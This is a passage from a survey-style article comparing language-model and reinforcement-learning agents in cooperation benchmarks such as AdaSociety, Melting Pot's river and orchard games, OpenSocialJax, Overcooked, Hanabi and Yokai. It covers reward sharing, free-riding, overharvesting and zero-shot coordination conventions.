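On the Easy task, agents earned a reward of 0.843 when everyone shared and 0.873 when almost nobody did. On the Hard task, they completed the same proportion of hammers and torches in one coalition of eight as in much smaller groups, and their rewards differed by only 0.04. Both differences in reward are well within the variation between runs. Sharing made incomes more equal, but there is no sign that it made the agents produce more.

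If we treat this as a measurement of the gain from structure, the gain for the whole group is about zero. The measurement is rough because each average comes from only three runs, and on the Hard task both mini-games had coalitions of some kind. Individual players may still have gained or lost a lot. In the example above, a carpenter earned 5 without sharing but would have earned 22.50 if all four had split the same total equally.

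The pattern fits agents that cooperate by default. Such agents can look very capable in a benchmark where cooperation is nearly always best for the group, even if they ignore who their partners are. PPO agents had the opposite problem in Contract and Negotiation, where they mostly kept their hammers and worked alone.

Social Structure-Hard had the highest reward of the Hard tasks, 0.789, although the agents completed only 66% of the hammers and 68% of the torches. The agents were placed in groups of four, but comparing this task with the others can't show whether the groups raised the reward, because the prompt was also different. Agents can also earn a lot from coal and iron without making more tools.

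### Where the curriculum learner fell behind

GPT-4 scored 0.650 in Contract-Hard, against 0.277 for the curriculum learner. The curriculum learner had scored 0.647 at the end of its first stage of training, when Huang and colleagues forced all agents into one group.

These figures use the same scale. Huang and colleagues label the results for each training stage "group rewards" and the main results "average individual reward", but the final-stage values are 0.914 for Easy and 0.277 for Hard in both.

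The comparison is also closer than it first appears, because GPT-4's agents had all joined one coalition, which gave both methods the same ties. The two did about equally well. The curriculum learner had discovered the crafting recipes through practice and controlled each step itself, while GPT-4 had the recipes in its prompt and hand-written code that moved its agents. On the Easy task, the curriculum learner scored 0.975 with everyone in one group, against GPT-4's 0.843.

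GPT-4's large advantage in Contract-Hard therefore seems to come from its choice of coalition, or from the curriculum learner forgetting how to cooperate before it had to choose. It doesn't seem to come from using a coalition better once one existed. GPT-4 also had a worked example of the coalition choice that included the successful answer.

Both methods had help with this decision. The curriculum learner had practised under the arrangement described to GPT-4, but nothing in its final stage directed it back to a common group. GPT-4 still had access to the example when it chose.

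### Does the help count against GPT-4?

Huang and colleagues could reply that prior knowledge is what a language model brings to a game. People also read the rules before they play, and already knowing that toolmakers and miners should work together doesn't count against them. The researchers openly report that GPT-4 recognised the importance of cooperation after "being informed of the game rules and the capability differences". The RL agents received no such text, but unlike GPT-4 they could practise.

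This is a good reply if the question is which complete system earns more. A company running a team of agents in AdaSociety would care about the score and could write any prompt it liked. GPT-4 with its harness clearly won on score in 2024.

This reply is weaker if the question is whether GPT-4 can work out how to use social ties. What the model learned in training counts as its own knowledge, but the researchers supplied the advice for this game and the code that finds the shortest path. With only one version of the prompt, we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. Even stating the rules helps GPT-4, because the order of production is a large part of what players in AdaSociety are meant to discover.

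But the paper was mainly meant to introduce an environment, and Huang and colleagues describe the results as initial and preliminary. They did not try to isolate what GPT-4 gained from its social ties. It is a mistake to read the phrase about limited effectiveness as a finding about language models in general.

### A 2024 result

GPT-4 is also an old model. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these mini-games with a language model from 2025 or 2026. The later version of Huang and colleagues' paper has the same GPT-4 scores, and Zhang and colleagues' later work in AdaSociety used only RL. Current models are far better at long tasks than GPT-4 was, so we may learn little about how they would play from its invalid plans and lapses of memory. A higher average score wouldn't show whether they had also stopped giving hammers to strangers.

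Newer models may not need to be given the crafting rules. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in games whose rules are partly hidden. In one game, apples grow only if the players keep a river clean. A player's last two tool pickups, in order, determine what it can clean. Seven of the 16 possible pairs work, and the game reassigns the effects in each episode. There are more than 57 million possible sets of rules, so a model can't simply remember the right one.

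The prompt gives the general rules of the game but not what each pair does, so players have to try the pairs on the waste and see what happens. They play five rounds on the same map, and the harness carries their test results and short written lessons from one round to the next. Guo and colleagues found that agents discovered nearly all the recipes they learned in the first two rounds. No model's agents found every recipe, but not every agent needed to know them all, because players with different tools could divide the work.

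Finding the rules often raised the agents' rewards, but it did not reliably keep them cooperating. Fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning as the rounds went on.

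## Shared resources on grid worlds: Melting Pot and its successors

The river-cleaning game in OpenSocialJax belongs to a family of grid worlds whose players depend on a shared resource but keep their own rewards. Many of these games come from Melting Pot, a set of tests that researchers at DeepMind published in 2021. The rules don't include coalitions, so a player that cooperates has no guaranteed share in the benefits. Researchers can guarantee a share by pooling the players' rewards, and RL agents then do far better. Studies of language-model agents in these games have mostly looked at whether the agents cooperate without that guarantee.

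### Training with one group, testing with another

Because good results in self-play may not carry over to strangers, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed a test with unfamiliar partners. They call the physical game, with its map, objects and rules, the substrate. The test has three steps:

1. A group of policies trains in the substrate, with unlimited practice.
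2. The researchers draw the players under test, the focal population, at random from this group. They put them into the same game with a background population, a set of policies that they trained separately and now hold fixed.
3. They average the total reward of the focal players. The background players' rewards don't count towards this score.

The focal players have never met the background players and no longer update their policies. In some tests the focal players are the majority and have to cope with a few background players. In others they are a minority and have to fit in with the majority's habits. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one policy to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the position of a self-driving car company, which can't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road.

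The random draw makes fixed roles risky. A group that trained with one permanent cleaner may enter a test with no cleaner, or with three. To do well, each policy has to respond to what the others are doing and do whatever job remains.

In the original experiments, each agent trained for a billion steps. Leibo and colleagues tested three RL methods, each in an ordinary version and in a "prosocial" version that shared reward among the players during training. In Clean Up, the river game, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random players. But across all the games, the prosocial agents did worse than the ordinary ones. This was partly because they had practised only with other cooperators and had not learned when to stop cooperating, so defectors could exploit them.

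### A river and an orchard

In Clean Up, seven players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. The apples grow in an orchard, but waste builds up in a nearby river, and above a certain level of pollution no apples grow at all. A player has to leave the orchard to remove waste and earns nothing while cleaning. The clean river is a public good because players who did no cleaning can pick the apples too, so each player would prefer that someone else did the work.

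Commons Harvest requires restraint instead of work. Apples again pay 1, but an eaten apple grows back only if others remain within two cells of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| Two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| One | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a patch with only one or two apples left is unlikely to regrow much in that time. A player on its own would leave the last few apples until just before the episode ends. If there are rivals, they may eat any apple it leaves, so it has a reason to eat the apple now.

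In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed RL policies trained on the group's reward with policies trained on individual reward, and found that games differ in how many players must cooperate to maintain a shared resource. In Clean Up, a few players can keep the river clean for everyone. Apples grew once three players cooperated, and with enough cooperators, a player got more reward by leaving the cleaning to them. In Commons Harvest, almost everyone has to avoid overpicking the orchard, and in the open version a single selfish player severely reduced everyone else's reward.

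### What RL agents gain from shared rewards

SocialJax contains fast versions of nine such games. Guo and colleagues used them to train PPO agents that exchange part of their rewards. Agent i keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 players, so it receives

Uᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ.

With seven players and s = 1/4, an agent gets 0.25 for each apple it eats and 0.125 for each apple another player eats, so another player's apple is worth half as much to it as its own. This ratio is 0 when nobody shares and 1 when everyone shares equally. The table shows the average returns.

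| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |

Agents trained with the same method play the same game with and without a tie, and the gain from structure is very large. But each group trained and played under a single sharing rule and only with familiar partners, so the results don't show whether the agents would adjust if the sharing stopped.

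In Clean Up, agents earned less under equal sharing than under partial sharing. When all players receive the same reward, an agent can hardly tell which of its own actions helped, and a lazy agent earns as much as a busy one. The agents still cleaned about as many river tiles under equal sharing (110) as under the best ratio (107), so the lost income probably came from poor timing or inefficient harvesting.

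These experiments have also become much faster to run. On one graphics processor, a billion steps of a simple two-player game took less than three hours, compared with 150 hours or more with the original software. Most researchers who test language models in these games can now train an RL baseline.

### Language models among greedy bots

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put language-model agents into Commons Harvest. GPT-4 chose the actions, and the older GPT-3.5 handled most other tasks, such as planning. The harness listed nearby objects and their coordinates in words. The model could send its agent to a position, explore, stay put, or fire a beam that removes another player for five steps. The prompt explained how apples regrow.

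The researchers ran each condition ten times. Groups of three agents earned the most when they had no instructions about their character, less when told to be selfish, and least when told to be cooperative. The cooperative agents rarely fired the beam at anyone, although it was the only way to stop a player from stripping a tree. The instructions made little difference to how often agents headed for a tree's last apple, so the cooperative agents were no better at looking after the trees.

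In another condition, two agents played with two RL bots that had learned in training to over-harvest and attack. The bots came from a later version of Melting Pot. They earned more than the agents on average, but in half of the runs at least one agent beat a bot. The bots attacked almost five times as often, but the agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit. It's unclear which side damaged the trees more, because it was the agents according to the main text but the bots according to a figure caption and the discussion.

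This doesn't show that RL plays Commons Harvest better than GPT-4. The bots were deliberately destructive background players, and a greedy player will often out-earn a restrained neighbour even though both end up with less. A proper comparison would keep the two bots, replace the agents with trained RL policies and check whether those policies earned more than the agents did.

Mosquera and colleagues also tested what agents do with information about one another. They told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish. The other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him, compared with about half if they had chosen targets at random. So the agents could treat one player differently once they knew something about him, but they were much worse at working out for themselves that the bots threatened the trees.

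### Guessing what a partner will do

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model and RL agents against the same background players in four Melting Pot games: a two-player cooking game, a prisoner's dilemma, and two versions of rock-paper-scissors played by collecting tokens. Neither Clean Up nor Commons Harvest was included. The tests covered 30 scenarios, with five episodes for each.

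Their GPT-4 agent writes down guesses about another player's strategy, such as that it always plays rock. It uses each guess to predict what the player will do next, then updates the guess's value V:

V ← V + 0.3(r − V),

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Once V reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that guess. If a guess starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row bring it to 0.76, and one mistake then drops it to 0.23. The agent can therefore abandon a guess quickly when its partner changes.

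The RL baselines were PPO and OPRE, one of the methods in the original Melting Pot experiments. Another baseline, PlanReAct, used the same language model and planner but made no explicit guesses. The table shows average rewards in five of the scenarios.

| Game and partner | GPT-4 with guesses | PlanReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, skilled partner | 628.3 | 402.9 | 244.0 | 21.5 |
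| Cooking, unhelpful partner | 426.8 | 292.6 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Dilemma, partner always cooperates | 78.7 | 78.8 | 40.0 | 102.5 |
| Dilemma, partner always defects | 21.9 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 34.5 |
| Dilemma, partner copies the agent's last choice | 52.5 | 42.2 | 15.4 | 37.4 |

The GPT-4 agent did better overall than both RL methods in three of the four games. PPO scored zero in the cooking game, which is the kind of failure Melting Pot was designed to find. PPO had learned one half of a shared job in self-play and couldn't complete the job when its partner didn't do the other half.

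In rock-paper-scissors, both RL methods scored close to zero, while the GPT-4 agent earned between 13 and 64 per episode in the two-player version. A score near zero doesn't necessarily mean poor play, because a player that mixes the three choices perfectly also averages zero against any opponent. Self-play tends to reward this way of playing. The RL agents failed to take advantage of predictable opponents, but they didn't lose to them by much either.

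In the prisoner's dilemma, OPRE averaged 48.8 across the ten scenarios and the GPT-4 agent averaged 40.8. The GPT-4 agent beat OPRE in only two scenarios, both with partners that responded to its choices. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE scored higher because it collected tokens more efficiently, since the GPT-4 agent often crossed the map for tokens when there were closer ones. Scores in these games depend on navigation as well as social judgement, and the language model navigated poorly even with a hand-written pathfinder.

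PlanReAct is the cleaner comparison because it had the same model, rules and pathfinder, so the guesses probably explain most of the difference in scores. The agent that made guesses scored about 225 points more with a skilled cook and 35 more against a player that always chose rock. In the prisoner's dilemma, it scored 10 more with the partner that copied its last choice, but no more with partners that always cooperated or always defected.

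### One program for ten players

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked language models to write the policy as Python code. Ten players all run the same program, which can read the entire map and call ready-made pathfinding functions. After a test, the model sees its code and the average reward, then writes an improved version. It does this three times.

Gallego used a version of Clean Up in which each cleaning action takes 1 off the player's reward, and Gathering, in which players collect apples and can shoot rivals out of the game for 25 steps. The table shows the group's total reward per step. In the rows marked "with social measures", the model also received information on how equal the players' incomes were, how long the apples lasted and how many players were still in the game.

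| Method | Gathering | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with social measures | 4.59 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward only | 4.58 | 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with social measures | 3.53 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward only | 3.47 | 1.14 |
| Hand-written apple collector | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| RL baseline | 0.77 | −0.16 |

The social measures helped in Clean Up because a low reward there can mean either that too few players are cleaning, so the apples run out, or that too many are, which wastes effort. The average reward may be the same in both cases, but incomes are very unequal in the second because the cleaners do the work while others eat. A model can use this difference to decide whether its program should assign more or fewer cleaners. In one example, a program written using the social measures sent more players to the river as pollution rose, while one written using only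 reward never let more than four of the ten clean.

The RL baseline was a weak Q-learner, which stores a separate value for each action in each of 11,664 situations. It trained for 1,000 episodes, or about a million steps, a thousandth of what Leibo and colleagues gave their agents. PPO agents with shared rewards learned to clean the river in SocialJax, although the rules differ too much to compare the scores directly. Gallego's result shows that language models can write good programs for these games, but it gives little evidence of how those programs compare with well-trained RL policies.

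There is also no real dilemma when one author controls every player. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on Gallego's method, describes the resulting cooperation as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". A cleaner could earn more by picking apples, but the program doesn't give it that choice. The natural RL counterpart would be a team that trains on its total reward. To test whether the program can handle other players' interests, researchers could replace some of the ten players with others that follow different code.

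### Hidden rules and eight models

In OpenSocialJax, each agent makes its own decisions and scores only for what it eats. Guo and colleagues formed teams of five copies of one model. Every model played two games, each under three sets of hidden rules, with five rounds of up to 400 steps per set. The agents saw only the area around them and couldn't communicate.

In OpenCleanup, the river game with hidden tool recipes, waste comes in three shades, and agents have to lighten dark waste in stages before they can clear it. Each stage needs a different tool, so agents can divide the work. OpenHarvest is based on Commons Harvest, but its apples come in five colours and ripen over time. Hidden rules determine how much reward an apple gives at each stage of ripeness and how fast it grows back.

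Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. In OpenCleanup, its teams needed 157 steps on average to eat their first apple in the first round, but only 47 in later rounds, when they no longer had to test the tools. Nearly all the models improved from the first round to the second, but several then got worse.

The study's only baseline was a scripted policy in OpenHarvest that eats apples as soon as it can. All eight models beat it, though only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did so clearly. Without a trained RL baseline, the study can show that language-model agents fail to keep up cooperation, but not that they do worse than RL agents. Ordinary RL agents might do no better, since PPO agents that did not share rewards earned nothing in SocialJax's simpler version of Clean Up. Guo and colleagues regard training agents to adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge. Language models trained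 by RL in such dilemmas would be another useful comparison.

### Division of labour or free-riding?

To measure how widely a team shares the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculate the effective number of cleaners,

1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the waste tiles that the team clears. Some invented examples show how it works:

| Tiles cleared by each agent | Total | Effective number of cleaners |
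|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 40 | 2 |

This number fell over the five rounds for nearly every model. It rose only for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, apparently because the model took so long to learn the recipes.

A fall in the effective number isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a team starts in the top row of the table. A move to the third row looks like division of labour, because two agents have taken over all the cleaning and the river is as clean as before. A move to the bottom row looks like free-riding, because three agents have stopped cleaning and nobody has made up for them. The effective number is 2 in both cases, so only the total can distinguish them.

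Guo and colleagues compared total cleaning and returns in the second and fifth rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 teams and Gemma 4 31B teams cleaned almost as much in the fifth round as in the second, and their returns held steady or rose. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cleaned noticeably less and earned less, which fits free-riding. Claude's teams also had some of the most equal incomes, so the agents that cleaned don't seem to have sacrificed their own income for the others.

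The agents' notes suggest how free-riding spread. In one round, a GPT-6 Luna agent ate 39 apples without going near the river and noted that "prioritizing the orchard paid off". A teammate cleared 49 tiles and ate nothing. One GPT-6 Luna agent concluded that "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Each agent saw only its own apple count, so it could easily credit harvesting for a success that depended on other agents' cleaning. If several agents learn this lesson at once, too few are left to clean.

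### An orchard that never lasts

In OpenHarvest, every team ate its last apple before the round ended. Most teams did so early in every round, rather than in the final few steps, when it would be sensible because apples have no time to grow back.

Claude's teams kept their orchards going much longer. In one run, a Claude agent wrote after the first round: "Never take the last 3 of a patch." This is good advice because apples regrow much more slowly when few are left. The orchard lasted longest in the second round. From the third round on, almost all the Claude agents decided that holding back was pointless because the others would take the apples anyway. They weren't told in the prompt that the others were also copies of Claude. All five would have done better if they had all held back, but they had no contracts or reputations to enforce this.

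Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the differences between models. By the end, GPT-6 Sol's agents knew 78% of the rewards for the different apples, and Claude's knew 76%. But Claude's agents ate 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Sol and 35% to 46% for the rest. Claude's average return was 13.5 per agent, GPT-6 Sol's was 10.2, and the others averaged between 8.3 and 9.3.

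### One cooperator in a mixed team

Guo and colleagues also formed teams of five different models, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol played alongside Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. This is a form of cross-play, since each agent plays with others that may reason differently.

In OpenCleanup, DeepSeek's and Qwen's agents almost stopped cleaning, while Claude's share of the work grew. Claude's agent wrote of one teammate that "D never cleans" but kept clearing waste. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

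In OpenHarvest, the mixed team used up the orchard as fast as the weaker models had on their own. Claude's agent soon noticed that "apples held back mostly go to others" and stopped leaving them to regrow. Its income fell to about the same level as its teammates'.

Self-interest could explain both Claude's apparent generosity in one game and its apparent selfishness in the other. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a single cooperator among selfish players scored higher than selfish players did when nobody cooperated, because apples grow only if someone cleans. In OpenHarvest, an agent always scored higher by being selfish, however many of the others cooperated. If the same incentives applied in the mixed teams, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had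 good reason to clean the river in OpenCleanup when nobody else would, and to stop saving apples for its rivals in OpenHarvest.

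## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, Hanabi and Yokai

Players in Overcooked, Hanabi and Yokai all receive the same reward, so they can't gain by free-riding as they can in the river and orchard games. They also have no coalitions to join or shares to negotiate. They can still fail badly, because they have to settle without discussion who does which job and what their signals mean. These games therefore test only one part of social structure, namely the roles players take and the conventions they use to pass on information.

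Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without any joint training. The strict form allows developers to agree in advance on a general training method, but not on conventions for a particular game. Melting Pot also tests players with strangers, but they often have interests of their own.

### One light, two meanings

The game Cat & Dog shows why self-play goes wrong. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its main tests. A wall separates two players, Alice and Bob, and Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, or end the game, which earns 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses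 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

The conventions "on means cat" and "on means dog" both work perfectly. RL agents that train together have a strong incentive to settle on one of them, because signalling earns 10 and removing the wall earns only 5. But the game favours neither convention, so a pair learns one or the other by chance.

Suppose that training run A produces a policy for Alice and a policy for Bob, and so does run B. Let J(A, B) be the expected total reward when Alice's policy comes from run A and Bob's from run B. The self-play return of run A is J(A, A). The cross-play return of the two runs is

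½ [ J(A, B) + J(B, A) ].

Inter-seed cross-play is the average of this over pairs of runs that use the same method but different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training.

| What the two runs learned | Self-play return | Cross-play return |
|---|---|---|
| Both learned "on means cat" | 10 | 10 |
| One learned "on means cat", the other "on means dog" | 10 | −10 |
| Both learned to remove the wall | 5 | 5 |

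If many runs are trained and half learn each convention, about half the pairs match. Every run then scores 10 with itself, but inter-seed cross-play averages about 0. A method that always removes the wall scores lower in self-play but much higher with unfamiliar partners.

### What the RL remedies assume

Other-Play, introduced in 2020, uses a game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping the animals' names in Cat & Dog is one such relabelling. The method randomly relabels the game for one partner during training. The convention "on means cat" then succeeds only half the time, so removing the wall becomes the better choice. But researchers have to know the symmetries in advance. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that no single set of symmetries covered every kitchen in Overcooked, because the symmetries depend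 on the layout.

In Off-Belief Learning (OBL), from 2021, an agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them. The first reference policy acts at random. A random player's light carries no information about the animal, so Bob learns to ignore it and Alice learns to remove the wall. Researchers can repeat the process with the new policy as the reference, which produces OBL agents of level 2, 3 and so on. The method needs a simulator that can play out imagined versions of the game, and each level requires more computation. An OBL agent also can't learn a new convention during play, because it disregards what a particular partner's signals have come to mean.

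A third approach is to train with varied partners. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, trains an agent with self-play agents and their earlier saved versions. If half of these partners use one light convention and half use the other, removing the wall is again the best response. The approach assumes that the training partners resemble the strangers the agent will meet, and training many partners takes a lot of compute.

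Researchers have also added a strong entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices random, to PPO. This makes separate training runs less likely to settle on different arbitrary habits, but in some games the amount of randomness needed lowers the reward too much.

### Human-like partners in the original Overcooked

In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-4-turbo with partners trained to imitate human players. The model chose high-level actions such as fetching an onion, and the harness carried them out. Across five kitchens with two starting positions each, GPT-4-turbo outscored an imitation agent in all ten comparisons. It also outscored a PPO agent that had trained with an imitation partner in nine of the ten.

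GPT-4-turbo did less well when compared with Hidden-Utility Self-Play, an RL method designed for unfamiliar human partners. It scored higher in one of the six available comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in four. Agashe and colleagues ran only one game from each position, so some of these differences amount to a single delivered soup.

Work by Gessler and colleagues helps explain why PPO was so easy to outperform. They trained ten PPO agents separately in a kitchen called Counter Circuit. The agents averaged 163 points when paired with copies of themselves and 59 when paired with one another. The researchers then let training episodes begin from situations that had come up when different agents played together, though each agent still trained only with itself. The average score between different agents rose to 140. In another kitchen it rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents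 scored with copies of themselves.

The agents trained with PPO failed mainly because their partners' habits led to situations they had never practised, not because their conventions clashed. A language model that reads a new description of the kitchen at every step is less likely to have this problem. GPT-4-turbo's early success is therefore good evidence that it could cope with unfamiliar situations, but weak evidence that it could settle on a convention with an unfamiliar partner.

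Hanabi tests conventions much more directly. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and try to play five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give only a limited number of hints about a card's colour or number. Over three games with each partner, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.66 with itself, 15.00 with a level-1 OBL agent and 12.00 with a level-4 one. The Simplified Action Decoder, an RL agent trained by self-play, averaged 23.66 with itself but 11.33 with the level-1 agent and 8.00 with the level-4 one.

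GPT-4-turbo lost little when it changed partners, but its score started lower and so had less room to fall. Its score of 15.00 with the new partner comes from only three games, with a standard error of 2.94, so it doesn't show that GPT-4-turbo played better than in self-play. Level-1 OBL agents are also relatively easy partners, since their hints don't depend on conventions that a new partner wouldn't know.

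### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues used nine simple games in which it is easier to see what went wrong. They tested language-model text agents, which chose each move, and code agents, which wrote a program for each role in a single attempt, without being able to run it first. Both had instructions to do well with independently developed partners.

The table shows how often games ended in failure, which for Cat & Dog means a total of 0 or less. For text agents, two copies of the same model played together, first GPT-5.2 and then Grok 4.1 Fast. The code agents' results are averaged over five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

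| Game and problem | Text agents | Programs from one run | Same model, separate runs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog: signal or pay to show the truth | 9%, 53% | 0% | 37% | 51% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions: a similar choice over ten rounds | 16%, 4% | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| The same, but the sender can't see the signal it sends | 14%, 8% | 9% | 32% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi: one best convention | 10%, 23% | 1% | 22% | 31% |
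| Tiny Hanabi Fixed: two equally good conventions | 20%, 21% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Brittle Bridge: take turns to cross | 10%, 14% | 24% | 10% | 18% |
| Narrow Tunnel: let one player through first | 2%, 0% | 7% | 20% | 17% |
| Matrix Game: find an obvious meeting point | 22%, 34% | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Permuted Levers: pick the same lever | 2%, 2% | 38% | 10% | 12% |

In Cat & Dog, programs from the same run averaged 9.75 points. Programs from separate runs of the same model averaged 2.41, and those from different models averaged −0.51. All of them would have scored 5 points by removing the wall.

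The models often identified the signal as arbitrary but then treated one meaning as natural. Some programs treated "cat" and "light on" as the first items in their lists and paired them. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, and paired "cat" with "light off". A similar habit worked well in Tiny Hanabi Fixed because almost all the programs shared the same arbitrary convention of matching cards to actions in alphabetical order. They averaged 9.53 across different models, compared with 8 for the safe option.

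Text agents did worse when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. It acted as if its copy would interpret the light the same way, but the copy did not reliably do so.

Hayler and colleagues also added a short instruction to avoid any convention with an equivalent alternative and any division of roles that could be reversed. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast then removed the wall every time, but they also became too cautious. Over the ten rounds of Ad-Hoc Conventions, their average scores fell from 83 and 96 to exactly 50 because they kept giving up points to reveal the answer instead of learning a signal. The instruction helped code agents in few games besides Cat & Dog.

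Newer models did not reliably solve the problem. As a text agent, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 6% to 11% of trials. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but did so in 74% of trials at high effort.

### Programs written for strangers

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) reported much better results with language models that could test and revise their programs. Each run began in a fresh workspace with a description of the game's rules, observations and rewards. The model had up to two hours to write a program, watch it play with itself and improve it. It never saw a program from another run. The model was told to aim for a high score with independently developed partners, even if this somewhat lowered the program's score in self-play. The finished program played without further calls to the model.

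The researchers used Overcooked V2, which Gessler and colleagues had designed so that practice in more situations would not be enough. The required recipe changes, and only one cook can see it. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. There are three kinds of kitchen, each in a simple and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, at a cost of 5 points.
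- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to work out a signal.
- In Demo Cook, the informed cook can show its partner what to make by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

The table compares scores with partners from the same run and from separate runs. The middle column gives the best cross-play score of any RL method in the comparison.

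| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play RL: same run, separate runs | Best RL method: separate runs | GPT-6 Astra: same run, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154, −55 | 46 | 138, 137 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164, −12 | 83 | 152, 150 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145, −81 | 7 | 161, 155 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194, −30 | 23 | 214, 177 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172, 36 | 112 | 198, 191 |
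| Demo Cook, wide | 195, 40 | 62 | 213, 211 |

GPT-6 Astra's smallest lead was in the ring version of Grounded Coordination, 150 to 83. The highest RL score with strangers in any kitchen was 112, in simple Demo Cook, where GPT-6 Astra scored 191. That RL score came from the method that practises in more varied situations rather than from one designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored higher with their own partners than GPT-6 Astra did, because private signals let them avoid losing points by pressing the button. With strangers, the same signals led to so many wrong dishes that the average score was negative.

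Some programs formed conventions during play. In one by GPT-6 Astra, the informed cook puts a marker on a counter, watches which ingredient its partner adds, and reuses the signals that worked. GPT-6 Astra's program for the other cook treats a change of signal after cooking has begun as a correction, so each cook can adjust to the other.

The roles could also change. In one of Claude Fable 5.1's programs, the cook normally chooses the dish from its partner's signals. If it has food ready but has never received a usable signal, it puts an empty plate on the shared counter. The partner can see the recipe, so it can fill the plate with the right dish and pass it back.

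Programs by different leading models also worked well together. In every tested version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai, they scored higher than the best published inter-seed score for RL. This cross-model result matters because separate runs of one model might be compatible only through a quirk of that model. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scored 85 in the simple Demo Cook kitchen and less than 10 in both Test-Time kitchens.

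### Hidden colours in Yokai

In Yokai, players move face-down cards until each colour forms a connected group. They can look at cards privately and give limited hints, but they can't tell each other what they saw. A player can still learn about the cards from a partner's moves. If the partner has looked at two cards and then puts them side by side, the cards are probably the same colour.

On the nine-card version with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 when paired with themselves and 7.3 when paired with programs from other runs. Ordinary PPO also scored 7.5 with itself, but only 1.6 with partners from other runs. Other-Play had the highest score of the RL methods with partners from other runs, at 4.8.

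In the version with imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 and 6.5 in cross-play, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. The language models also scored about 8 in a sixteen-card version. The RL baselines scored at or near zero in both versions, even when paired with themselves. They had failed to learn the game, so those results don't show whether they would have had trouble with strangers. Only the nine-card version with perfect memory separates failure to learn the game from failure to cooperate with strangers.

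### Conventions in words

Experienced Hanabi players often agree on conventions that make a hint mean more than it literally does. In the beginner's level of the H-group conventions, a popular set, players normally discard the oldest card they have received no hint about. A partner who tells a player that this card is a 5 is therefore asking them to keep it, not to play it now.

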